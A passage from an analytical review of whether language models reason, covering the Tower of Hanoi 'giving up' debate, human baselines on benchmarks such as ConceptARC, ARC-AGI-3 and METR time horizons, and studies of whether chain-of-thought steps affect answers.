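A more careful version of Goedecke's idea is consistent with these objections. The drop was in thinking tokens, which come before the answer. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles the models often skip the intermediate positions and go straight to the final list of moves. A model that did this would write less working, lose track of the disks and make an early mistake, which is roughly what the Apple group saw. It would be unable to solve the puzzle this way, but might have solved it by a slower method.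 "Gave up" describes this poorly, because the model is more like a student who has too many multiplications to write out, does them in her head and gets them wrong.

The test with the algorithm could have helped answer this question, because a model that only lacked a method should have improved once it had one. Goedecke objected that the models already knew the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, so giving it to them added nothing. Shojaee and colleagues replied by repeating the test with checker jumping, whose solution is less familiar, and again found no real improvement. But the algorithm they supplied tries each possible move in turn and backtracks at dead ends. Following it still requires the whole search, so it would not have saved the models much work.

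The Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt has a different drawback. It moves a stack by first moving a smaller one, so anyone carrying it out by hand with eight disks has to track up to eight unfinished stages as well as the disks. Under a much easier rule, each odd-numbered move takes the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction and going from the last peg back to the first. Each even-numbered move is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk where it is. Following this rule requires only the current position and the move number, so a model's failure with it would be much better evidence that the model has trouble carrying out simple steps.

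### Failures on short puzzles

The strongest evidence that the models didn't give up comes from puzzles with short answers. Claude was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, sometimes breaking a rule by the fourth crossing. Models' accuracy also collapsed on checker jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves. Models would have little reason to avoid writing out an answer of 11 or 24 moves. Goedecke later added a note to his post calling this the best counter-argument he had seen.

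A defender could reply that a short answer may still take a lot of working to find, so a model trained to keep its working short might stop before finding it. This is possible for three pairs, but much less plausible for a transcript the Apple group published, in which Claude failed the crossing with only two pairs and a two-person boat.

Claude's text first rejected several legal crossings. In one case it claimed that an actor was with the wrong agent and without his own, when his own agent was standing beside him. It then accepted a crossing that really did break the rule, and concluded with "Perfect!" The instructions had included a valid five-move solution for two pairs, as an example of how to set out the answer. Copying it would have been by far the least work. Claude instead wrote a good deal of text and applied the rule wrongly in both directions, so on this occasion at least it didn't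 stop too soon. (The researchers made a small slip of their own. Their note on the illegal crossing puts the actor and the agent on the left bank, but they were on the right.)

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few river crossings with more than two pairs, so the models may not have encountered or memorised them. That might explain why the models did so much better on the Tower of Hanoi. If so, they succeeded there partly because the puzzle was familiar, which makes the 31-move solution less impressive and the 11-move failure on the river crossing less surprising.

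### Later tests

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried to distinguish between the explanations by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for the solution a few moves at a time. Each request gave the model the current position of the disks, starting from where its previous answer had ended. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Since no single answer was long, neither an output limit nor a tendency to avoid long answers can easily explain the failures.

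The researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in the structure of the puzzle. But their test doesn't rule out occasional slips as the cause, because the model still had to get every instalment right. A model with 99 percent accuracy per move would complete all 255 moves for eight disks only about 8 percent of the time, however the researchers divided them. The share of individual requests that succeeded would be more informative than the share of complete solutions.

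They also noticed that total token counts could mislead. A trial ended at the first mistake, so an early mistake produced a low total whatever the model had been doing. They therefore looked at the average number of tokens per request, which also fell on the largest puzzles. They take this to mean that the model implicitly recognises that the task is beyond it. That may be true, but it is a claim about something inside the model, and they counted only its output.

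In another version of the test, two copies of Gemini took turns proposing moves. They did worse and began to struggle with only four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves, but moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal, and their token use stayed high. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues remark that this system does not "give up". A simpler explanation for the high token use is that a repetitive conversation produces a lot of text. If so, token counts are weak evidence of whether a model has persisted or given up.

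Gemini did far better on river crossings once the researchers removed the impossible ones. It had little difficulty with two or three pairs and a boat for two, although most of the Apple group's models had failed with three pairs. It even solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These are easier than they sound, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. This keeps every actor with his own agent and takes 197 crossings. Still, the model was able to write nearly 200 correct moves in a row. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which take far fewer crossings but have very few solutions, so length was evidently not the main obstacle.

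Some failures do not look like giving up when researchers check the individual moves. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes how Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempted the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi without a thinking mode. Its moves were correct up to move 22, but at move 23 it put a large disk on a smaller one. It continued for about 40 more moves and wrote at move 63 that all the disks had reached the goal. The puzzle takes at least 127 moves with seven disks and 63 with six. A researcher who saw only that the answer was half the proper length might have concluded that the model had given up.

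Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) built a system that completed the 20-disk puzzle's 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Each call to a language model produced a single move from the current position, following a simple rule in the prompt, and the system chose each move by a vote among several calls. A model can therefore be accurate enough on single moves for a well-designed system to finish an enormous puzzle. The result doesn't show that the model could have finished alone, because ordinary software kept track of the position and counted the votes.

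Letting a model run code can also improve the outcome, but doesn't always. Khan and colleagues gave two models a code interpreter and a river crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty plan and presented the result as a solution. The reasoning model o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but its simulation exposed the fault, and it switched to a plan that worked. Khan and colleagues infer that the Apple study measured the handicap of working without tools. That may be true of o4-mini, but GPT-4o failed even with a tool.

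In 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results came from a training quirk in obsolete models, and that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". He gave no figures in the interview, though he said it would be interesting to revisit the results. Kambhampati agrees that newer models can go further before they fail, but he expects the improvement to be uneven and thinks that most of the time the models probably haven't learned the algorithm.

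To check Bubeck's claim, researchers would need to give the newer models the original puzzles, without code, and report both their scores and thinking tokens at each puzzle size. Even if the newer models succeeded, we wouldn't know why the older ones had failed, because further training could have removed a habit of stopping early or supplied a missing ability.

### Comparison with people

The Apple study had no human group, so we can't tell whether people would have done better. Goedecke would like to have the models' critics write out the ten-disk solution with pen and paper. At five seconds a move, this would take them about 85 minutes, and if they averaged one mistake per thousand moves, most of their lists would contain an error.

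Such a test would have to put people in the same conditions as the models. A person with a wooden puzzle can see where the disks are and will usually notice when a large one is about to go on top of a small one. The models had only the text. In a fairer comparison, people would write the moves without a puzzle in front of them, using scrap paper in place of thinking tokens. They should also have the same chance as the models to check their work before handing it in, since the researchers marked only the finished list.

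The number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty for people too. In 1985 Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon gave people several versions of the Tower of Hanoi with the same underlying structure but different stories and rules. Some took 16 times as long to solve as others. Uneven results across puzzles therefore don't distinguish models from people. Claude's failure with two pairs is different, because most adults could presumably copy a five-move solution from the instructions.

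### Separating "cannot" from "does not"

A decisive experiment would start by measuring how often the model gets a single move right. Researchers could show it each of the 1,023 positions in the ten-disk solution that require a move, many times each, and ask only for the next move. Multiplying the success rates would predict how often the model should complete the puzzle if independent slips were the only cause of failure. If the model completed the full puzzle about that often, slips would be enough to explain its failures. If it did much worse, something about producing the long answer must be causing the additional failures.

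Two controls would help to show whether a model gave up or was unable to go on. In one, the model would copy out a list of 1,023 moves already in the prompt. The answer is just as long but requires no puzzle-solving, so a model that abbreviates this list as well is avoiding length. In the other, the model would answer short questions about the long solution, such as which disk moves at move 700. You can work this out by halving 700 until it is odd, which takes two steps (350, then 175), and adding one, which gives disk 3. The length of the answer could not explain errors on such questions, although correct answers might only show that the model had learned this shortcut.

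The researchers would then vary the model's reasons for stopping while keeping the puzzle the same. They could tell the model that only a complete list would count, or delete the end of its working whenever it stopped early and make it continue. They could also train two copies of the model on unrelated tasks, rewarding one for short answers and the other for finishing long ones, such as copying out a telephone directory. Neither copy should see the Tower of Hanoi during this training, because it might learn how to solve the puzzle.

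Suppose the copy trained to finish long tasks then solved the ten-disk puzzle about as often as its accuracy on single moves predicted, while the other copy kept stopping early. We could reasonably say that the original model had been able to go on and didn't. If neither copy improved, and making the model continue only produced more wrong moves, the better explanation would be that it was unable to go on. We could never be quite certain of that, because another prompt might still succeed.

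## What happens when people and models take the same test

The Apple group tested no people, but other researchers have given people and language models the same or nearly the same problems. Most of the models in the four comparisons below are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the disagreements about how to run a fair comparison still matter.

### Nested grammar

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether language models match each verb to its subject when one subject-verb pair sits inside another. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", for example, "man" goes with "holds" and "keys" goes with "are". The researchers gave four sizes of GPT-2 the beginning of such a sentence and compared the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms,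 such as "holds" and "hold". Guessing would give the right form half the time.

The models made almost no mistakes on the inner verb when the sentence left out "near the cabinets". They did worse than chance on that verb when a three-word phrase like this was included and a singular noun like "man" stood between two plural ones. They stayed above chance on the outer verb, even though it is further from its subject, so distance alone doesn't explain the failure.

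The human scores came from an earlier study in Italian by some of the same researchers. People also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they stayed above chance. The result looked important because many linguists regard the ability to handle nesting as a hallmark of human language.

Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind objected that the people and the models had been prepared differently. Millière and Rathkopf explain that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models he tested did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. According to *Language Models as Models of Language*, he also found that people seemed to score near chance the first few times they saw the difficult structures, even after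 training.

So the original comparison didn't show that language models in general lack the ability. It may still have been right about GPT-2, because Lampinen used a later and much larger model. His examples may also have taught the model the task instead of just explaining it, although the same is true of the feedback people received. To separate teaching from explaining, researchers could put only simple sentences in the prompt and then test nested ones.

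### Letter-string analogies

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave analogy problems to GPT-3 and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. GPT-3 beat the average student on most types of problem, and Webb and his colleagues concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

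Critics suspected that GPT-3 relied on similar problems in its training data, so they changed the alphabet. Here are two stretches of a reordered alphabet that both sides used:

> … k w b f z t … q a h v g m …

Suppose q a h v changes to q a h m. What should k w b f change to? The first three letters stay the same. In this reordered alphabet, the next two letters after v are g and m, so the last letter moves forward two places. The next two letters after f are z and t, so the answer is k w b t.

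In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave 263 paid participants and three GPT models analogy problems with the ordinary alphabet, with reordered alphabets and with symbols in place of letters. On the simplest problems, people were right 75 percent of the time, GPT-3 49 percent and GPT-4 45 percent. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores dropped when the alphabet was unfamiliar. But when the problems had one extra complication, such as a reversed string, people's average fell to 36 percent, and they did especially badly with symbols.

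In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that a reordered alphabet requires counting places in a list, which language models do badly. When they let a version of GPT-4 write and run code to look up the positions of letters, it got 70 of 120 problems right, doing about as well as the human participants. People have to keep track of positions too, as Millière and Rathkopf point out, but they can look back at the alphabet, so the extra demand may hardly affect them.

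Code wasn't the only difference, however. Webb and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only an answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its working at length, which might have helped on its own. Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet, which is most of the counting that a one-place change requires. Other details support Webb's side. Of ten problems in which GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter, it got nine wrong, and in those nine it hadn't used code to measure the gap.

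Lewis and Mitchell's test with digits is harder to explain by counting. The task is to fill the blank in a grid such as this one, where the answer is 5:

> 2 5 6
> 5 6 2
> 6 2 _

GPT-4 scored 81 percent and people 72 percent when the blank was in its usual place at the end. When the blank could be anywhere, people scored 77 percent but GPT-4 only 48 percent. GPT-4 could correctly report where the blank was in all nine positions, so it hadn't simply misread the format. The drop may have occurred because a blank at the end lets the model answer by continuing the text, as it learned to do in training, while any other position adds an extra demand. But if GPT-4 could use the pattern only when the answer came last, its 81 percent overstated how well it had grasped the pattern.

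Hodel and West (2023) also changed the alphabet in *Response*, but they used human scores only to check that the new problems were valid, not as evidence for or against GPT-3's ability to reason. If hardly anybody finds the intended answer, the problem itself may be flawed. Using human scores this way avoids most of the objections to a human yardstick.

GPT-3 beat the students without showing that its ability was general, and GPT-4 may still have had some ability despite its later losses. Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for future work, so we can learn little about current systems from their scores.

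### Believable and unbelievable content

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) tested whether believable content affects models' reasoning as it affects people's. They wrote new problems, in case existing ones were in the training data, and gave them to people and to several models, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

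In the easiest task, people and models had to complete "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" by choosing whether seas are bigger or smaller than puddles. Both did well, and the odd content made little difference to their accuracy.

Syllogisms were harder. One argument was that all students read, some people who read also write essays, and therefore some students write essays. The conclusion is believable but doesn't follow, because the readers who write essays might not be students. Both people and models tended to accept arguments of this kind. Even among problems of the same type, those that people found hard tended to be hard for models too.

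The results differed on Wason's card task. Realistic rules generally helped both people and models, but the large models mostly outscored people, and people made different mistakes from the models. Both had to choose exactly two cards, so random guessing would be right one time in six. The scores therefore can't be compared with the 4 percent from the 1970 experiments, in which people could choose any number of cards.

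The syllogism results support the parity argument because people and models show the same bias on the same problems. But a model may have learned the bias from text in which people show it, so the cause could be different in models and in people.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later studies that found similar effects with other rules of logic. But the bias has almost disappeared in some newer models. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), the accuracy of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters fell from 82 percent when logic agreed with intuition to 35 percent when the two conflicted, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell only from 100 to 99. Training a model to write out its reasoning doesn't guarantee such a small drop, since the "thinking" version of Qwen3-Next fell from 86 to 58.

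In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) gave a modified card task to people and to three families of models. In English, people answered correctly 19 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for ChatGPT, 98 percent for Claude and 100 percent for Gemini. The models still made human-like errors on tasks that relied on rules of thumb instead of deduction.

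The best models make hardly any mistakes on this task, so the parity argument is hardly needed to excuse them. But their high scores don't prove that they reason, because Wason's task is famous and they will have learned from many explanations of it, which might help even with a modified version.

### ConceptARC

ConceptARC is a set of grid puzzles based on Chollet's ARC. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", and their designers meant them to be easy for people. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) reports that people scored above 80 percent on every concept, while GPT-4 scored below 30 percent on all but one.

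Two years later, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested three reasoning models on 480 of these puzzles. The group, mostly from the Santa Fe Institute, presented each puzzle both as an image and as rows of numbers, with a number for each colour. These are the percentages of correct grids at the first attempt:

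| | Numbers | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | Not tested | 73.0 | Not tested |

The model o3 did slightly better than people when it was given numbers and they were given images, but far worse than people when it was given images too.

Beger and colleagues also asked models and people for the rule behind each answer and compared it with the one the designers had intended. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often, sort them by their code numbers and take the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer. When the models worked from numbers and could use Python, about 27 percent of the correct grids from o3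 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about 19 percent for Claude and 7 percent for people.

The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19 percent of the rules that people gave with correct grids, often because the rules were unclear or missing. If all of those answers had relied on unintended rules, the human figure would be 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true gap could be well below 20 points. The study also has no human rules for incorrect grids.

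People also couldn't use some of the models' shortcuts, because someone looking at a red square and a blue one doesn't see that one has a smaller code number. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if they worked from numbers, which nobody has tested. They reply that they are disputing the claim that a high score on the number version shows humanlike abstraction. That reply is fair, because their evidence against the claim doesn't depend on what people would do with the same numbers, although the comparison between 27 and 7 percent does.

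When the puzzles were shown as images, the models' accuracy understated how often they found the intended rule. When o3 could use Python, it stated the intended rule for 40 percent of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29 percent. It had found the rule for some of the puzzles it failed, so those failures must have come from reading or drawing the grid.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models whose parameters anyone can download on 1,600 new puzzles, which can't have been in the models' training data. The best model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, got 63.5 percent of the test grids right, but its accuracy was 83 percent on puzzles about finding the centre of something and only 33 percent on puzzles about counting.

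Each new puzzle had ten test grids, and the best model solved all ten in fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. A model with an independent 63.5 percent chance on each grid would solve all ten only about 1 percent of the time (0.635¹⁰). The best model's successes evidently cluster, as one would expect if it had found a general rule for some puzzles and not for others. Without human scores on the new puzzles, we can't say whether people would be more consistent than the model.

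### What goes into a human baseline

The per-concept results from 2023 imply that people averaged at least 87 percent on ConceptARC, but Beger and colleagues report 73 percent using data from the same study. The scores differ probably mainly because Beger and colleagues counted only each person's first answer, whereas the original researchers allowed three attempts. If o3's first answers had been compared with the best of each person's three attempts, people would have scored higher than o3.

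The choice of people matters too. Lewis and Mitchell's paid participants did better than Webb's students on the simplest letter problems with the ordinary alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that differences in the participants or the procedure could explain this. Either way, a model that scored between the two groups would be above "human level" compared with Webb's students and below it compared with Lewis and Mitchell's participants.

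*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as the human baseline. That seems sensible for general abilities but would be a very low standard for molecular biology. Actual baselines vary a lot, as three other papers show. *TasteVal* (2026) tests judgement about research, *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests a range of cognitive abilities, and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) is about combining human and machine answers.

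| | People | Preparation, time and pay | Aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal* | 24 researchers with relevant experience | 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand | An AI to write code, but not to design experiments or interpret results |
| *AwarenessBench* | 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers | Up to about five hours, for $70 | Pen and paper, calculators and dictionaries, but no search engines or AI |
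| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | 420 online workers, after exclusions | About 53 minutes on average, at £15 an hour | The internet and AI tools, if they didn't rely on AI alone |

These arrangements suit different purposes, but calling all three results "human performance" would be misleading. A person who can consult a chatbot is a poor baseline for how people reason unaided, but may be the right one for an employer who wants to know what a new system would add.

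Testing only a few people also makes the human average uncertain. If the scores of 12 people vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average for the wider group they represent could be 9 or 10 points above or below theirs. Testing each person on more questions would help only a little, because much of the uncertainty comes from who happened to take part.

Low pay or a dull task can make people score below their ability. Researchers therefore include attention checks, such as an easy question unrelated to the task, and exclude people who fail them. Lewis and Mitchell rejected four of their 263 participants this way. Strict exclusions raise the human score, though, and researchers rarely discard careless answers from models.

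Researchers also have to choose between the average and the best person. TasteVal has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt. If each of k people independently has a probability p of solving a problem, the probability that at least one of them solves it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each person independently has a 60 percent chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 84 percent for two people and 99 percent for five. A team can therefore report almost perfect human performance by testing more people, even though the average person fails four times in ten. A fair comparison would give the model five attempts against the best of five people, or compare the model's average with the people's average.

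Readers can correct for these choices only if they know about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, but its requirements for human baselines are not specific to those fields. It asks developers to state how many people they tested, how they recruited them, and what qualifications they had. Developers should also describe the testing conditions and any differences from the model's test, and justify their summary score if it is neither the average nor the measure used for the model. If there was no human baseline, they should explain why.

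Deciding what counts as the same conditions is harder. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving both sides the same instructions, answer format and tools. On ConceptARC, that could mean making people read grids of numbers, which would handicap the people, or making models read images, which would handicap the models. In the grammar experiments, giving both sides only the same sentences would have left the people without the training they seem to have needed. Conditions that place similar demands on both sides are often fairer than identical ones, though harder to describe. Researchers could run the test both ways and report how much the results differ.

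### ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the player gets no instructions. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains, the player has to discover what the actions do, which object they control and what counts as winning. Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency in learning underlies the scoring. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's own paper, the score for a completed level is

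(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is a human baseline, which the paper calls the "upper-median best human action count". A system that takes 100 actions when the baseline is 10 scores 1 percent, and one that takes twice the baseline scores 25 percent. Beating the baseline can raise the score for a level to at most 115 percent.

The foundation also says that humans solve 100 percent of the games. This probably means that people have solved every game, not that every person can solve them all. For ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts, but the average participant solved about 60 percent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that in a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, more than 1,200 people played over 3,900 games, "most successfully", so some of them failed.

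Solving every game also doesn't guarantee a score of 100 percent. Someone who finishes every level but takes 40 percent more actions than the baseline scores about 51 percent. Many ordinary players would presumably score well below 100 percent on the scale used for the models.

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out, the best model scored about half a percent. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes back its actions and manages its record of what has happened. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing that record.

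The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the like-for-like figure. That is right for comparing Astra with other models, but it leaves open which harness makes for a fairer comparison with people. People remember earlier moves without special software, so one could see OpenAI's features as removing an obstacle that people don't face, or as help from the designers, especially if OpenAI developed them with games like these in mind. To find out which, researchers could try the same features on unfamiliar tasks that also require a long memory.

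Very different performances can also produce the same score. Astra could score about 63 percent by finishing every level with 26 percent more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on some levels and failing the rest. The first result would suggest that it learns slightly inefficiently, and the second that it has serious gaps. The score also doesn't count the computation a model does between actions. People can also think for as long as they like, but a model might work through far more possibilities before it moves.

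*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) treats such comparisons as diagnostic references, not as definitions of what reasoning should be. That seems the right way to use Astra's results. They show that a model can now learn some unfamiliar games about as efficiently as the baseline player, at least with suitable software, but not that it learns them in the same way.

### Human time as a unit of measurement

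METR uses people for a different purpose. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, gives the tasks to the model and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵝ),

where t is the human time, H is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the probability is one half. If H were 60 minutes and β were 1, the model would complete 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

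In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It later corrected an error that had raised the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May 2026, it had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

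A horizon of 320 minutes uses human time as a unit, much as horsepower is a unit for engines. It doesn't mean that the model works for 320 minutes or can do everything a person could do in that time, and the model doesn't have to work the way a person does.

The unit still depends on careful measurements of people. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that answer without a chain of thought, reports 733 human attempts at problems from 12 families of tests. Only the 495 correct attempts counted towards the human times. If one person solves a problem in an hour and another abandons it after three, the recorded time is one hour. Leaving out failures can therefore make hard problems look shorter than they are for most people, which would make the models' horizons look shorter too.

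Human time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. A task may take an hour because it involves a lot of typing or because it requires an idea that is hard to find. A time horizon therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and a long one doesn't necessarily indicate reasoning. At five seconds a move, a person would need about two months without a break to complete the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The ten-line program can do it every time, so its time horizon, measured on that puzzle alone, is more than two months.

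## Does it matter how a right answer was reached?

METR counts a task as complete if the result is right, however the model reached it. Someone who cares only about results can also ignore how people reach theirs, and does not need Bubeck's claim that a model reasons like a human. Anyone who thinks the method matters has to know how both the model and people reach their answers. There is a good deal of evidence against relying on either of the obvious sources, the model's chain of thought and people's own accounts of how they reached their answers.

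### Training on the wrong working

Kambhampati's group at Arizona State ran the best-known experiments on whether the content of a chain of thought matters. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training text contained a maze, then a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had solved it, then the path.

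A* always explores next the cell with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the number of rows plus columns between the cell and the goal. A cell four steps from the start, and three columns and two rows from the goal, has a value of 9. The record lists each cell that A* considers or finishes with, in order. Because these records follow exact rules, the researchers could write a program to check every one that a model produced. Nobody can do this for the long, rambling English of a commercial model.

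The researchers trained another model on shuffled records, so that each maze came with the search of a different maze but kept its own correct path. They trained a third model on only mazes and paths. On mazes like those in training, the model trained on correct records found a legal path 79.9 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for the model trained on shuffled records and 10 percent for the model trained without records. On a different kind of maze, made by scattering walls at random, the model trained on shuffled records outperformed the one trained on correct records by much more, 89.1 percent to 56.2 percent.

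The model with shuffled records never wrote a valid search of the maze it was given, so its text did not describe how it found the path. The records evidently still helped, and Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that a consistent pattern is the reason. Accuracy fell when they shuffled only some of the records and recovered as they shuffled nearly all of them.

Even models trained on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid one before a correct path. In one test, only about 52 percent of the correct paths for the hardest mazes came with a valid record. The researchers infer that the model had learned the algorithm's style but not its mechanism. That inference may be premature, because a single wrong operation made a record invalid. At five tokens per operation, the records for these mazes contain about 850 operations, so a model that got 99.92 percent of them right would write a valid record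 only about half the time.

The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to explain by slips. As this further training raised one model's accuracy from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, the share of its correct paths that came with a valid record fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

These were small networks trained only on mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 in the same ways. Kambhampati and colleagues describe Llama and Qwen models that learned to answer ordinary questions better from wrong working than from correct working. But all of these experiments show what a model can do after deliberate training on bad working, not whether the working contributes nothing to the answer in a model with the usual training.

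### Dots in place of words

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced a model's written reasoning with rows of dots. In one task, the model had to determine whether any three strings of digits in a list add up to zero when each column is added separately and only the last digit is kept. For the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the answer is yes, because the last three strings give 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3, which both make 10. With 12 strings in the list, a model with 34 million parameters scored 66 percent when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing on this test, and 100 percent with dots before the answer.

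Dots can help because each one, like any other token, gives the network another pass. The network can add the first and second strings at one dot and the first and third at the next, then use all the results to produce its answer. This works only if the problem splits into parts that don't depend on each other. Unlike a written number, a dot doesn't record what the network has just computed, so the network soon runs out of layers in a long series of dependent steps.

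It was also hard to train models to use the dots. Models trained on dots alone, with slightly longer lists, scored about 71 percent, no better than models without dots. They succeeded only when the training also included written solutions that split the problem into independent parts. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with dots on ordinary tests. So the 2024 result proved that meaningless tokens can help a model reach an answer, but it was little evidence of what role the words played in the chatbots people actually used.

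Some much larger models now benefit from dots without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that dots and similar filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31 to 61 percent. Accuracy rose only from 21 to 24 percent when the model had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.

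Brauer and colleagues then looked inside the model as it solved the equations. With dots, the calculation resembled the one the model does when it answers immediately, but it was spread over more positions. With written steps, each intermediate value appeared in the network just before the model wrote it. Dots can therefore replace written steps on some problems, even though the model uses the two differently.

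### Steps that make no difference

A group from Northeastern University and Berkeley tested much larger models on ordinary mathematics problems. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, cut off a chain of thought after a given step, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability of the answer it had reached with the full chain. They then slightly altered the numbers in that step and measured the probability again. They did this first with the earlier steps intact, and then with the numbers in those steps altered too. (The Zhao who led this study is not the one who led the letter experiment.)

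The score for a step is the average size of the two changes:

score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

If altering a step lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.8 in the first case and from 0.4 to 0.1 in the second, the score is 0.2. The researchers call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps and about 30 percent of Nemotron3-Super-120B's were decorative. Nemotron did nearly as well after the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but its accuracy dropped quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones.

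A step can be worth taking even if it scores low. If a shopkeeper counts the till twice and gets the same total, the second count changes nothing, but it would have mattered if the first had been wrong. The test with altered earlier steps partly addresses this by giving a check something to correct. Sometimes the chain included a correct check and the model still gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered numbers. Zhao, Sun and colleagues got the right answer in up to about half of these cases by changing the model's activations while it processed the check. These cases are better evidence of idle checking than the low scores are, because the check was needed and had no effect.

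The researchers call their method approximate, and they tested it mostly on mathematics. Their result supports the claim that models could do without many of the individual steps, but it doesn't show that they could do without the whole chain. The damage from removing the high-scoring steps suggests that they couldn't.

### Chains of thought on harder problems

Several studies from 2026 suggest that whether the reasoning steps matter depends largely on how hard the problem is for the model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in a correct chain of reasoning, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, then reached a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3 percent on general knowledge, and 40.9 percent on harder reasoning tasks.

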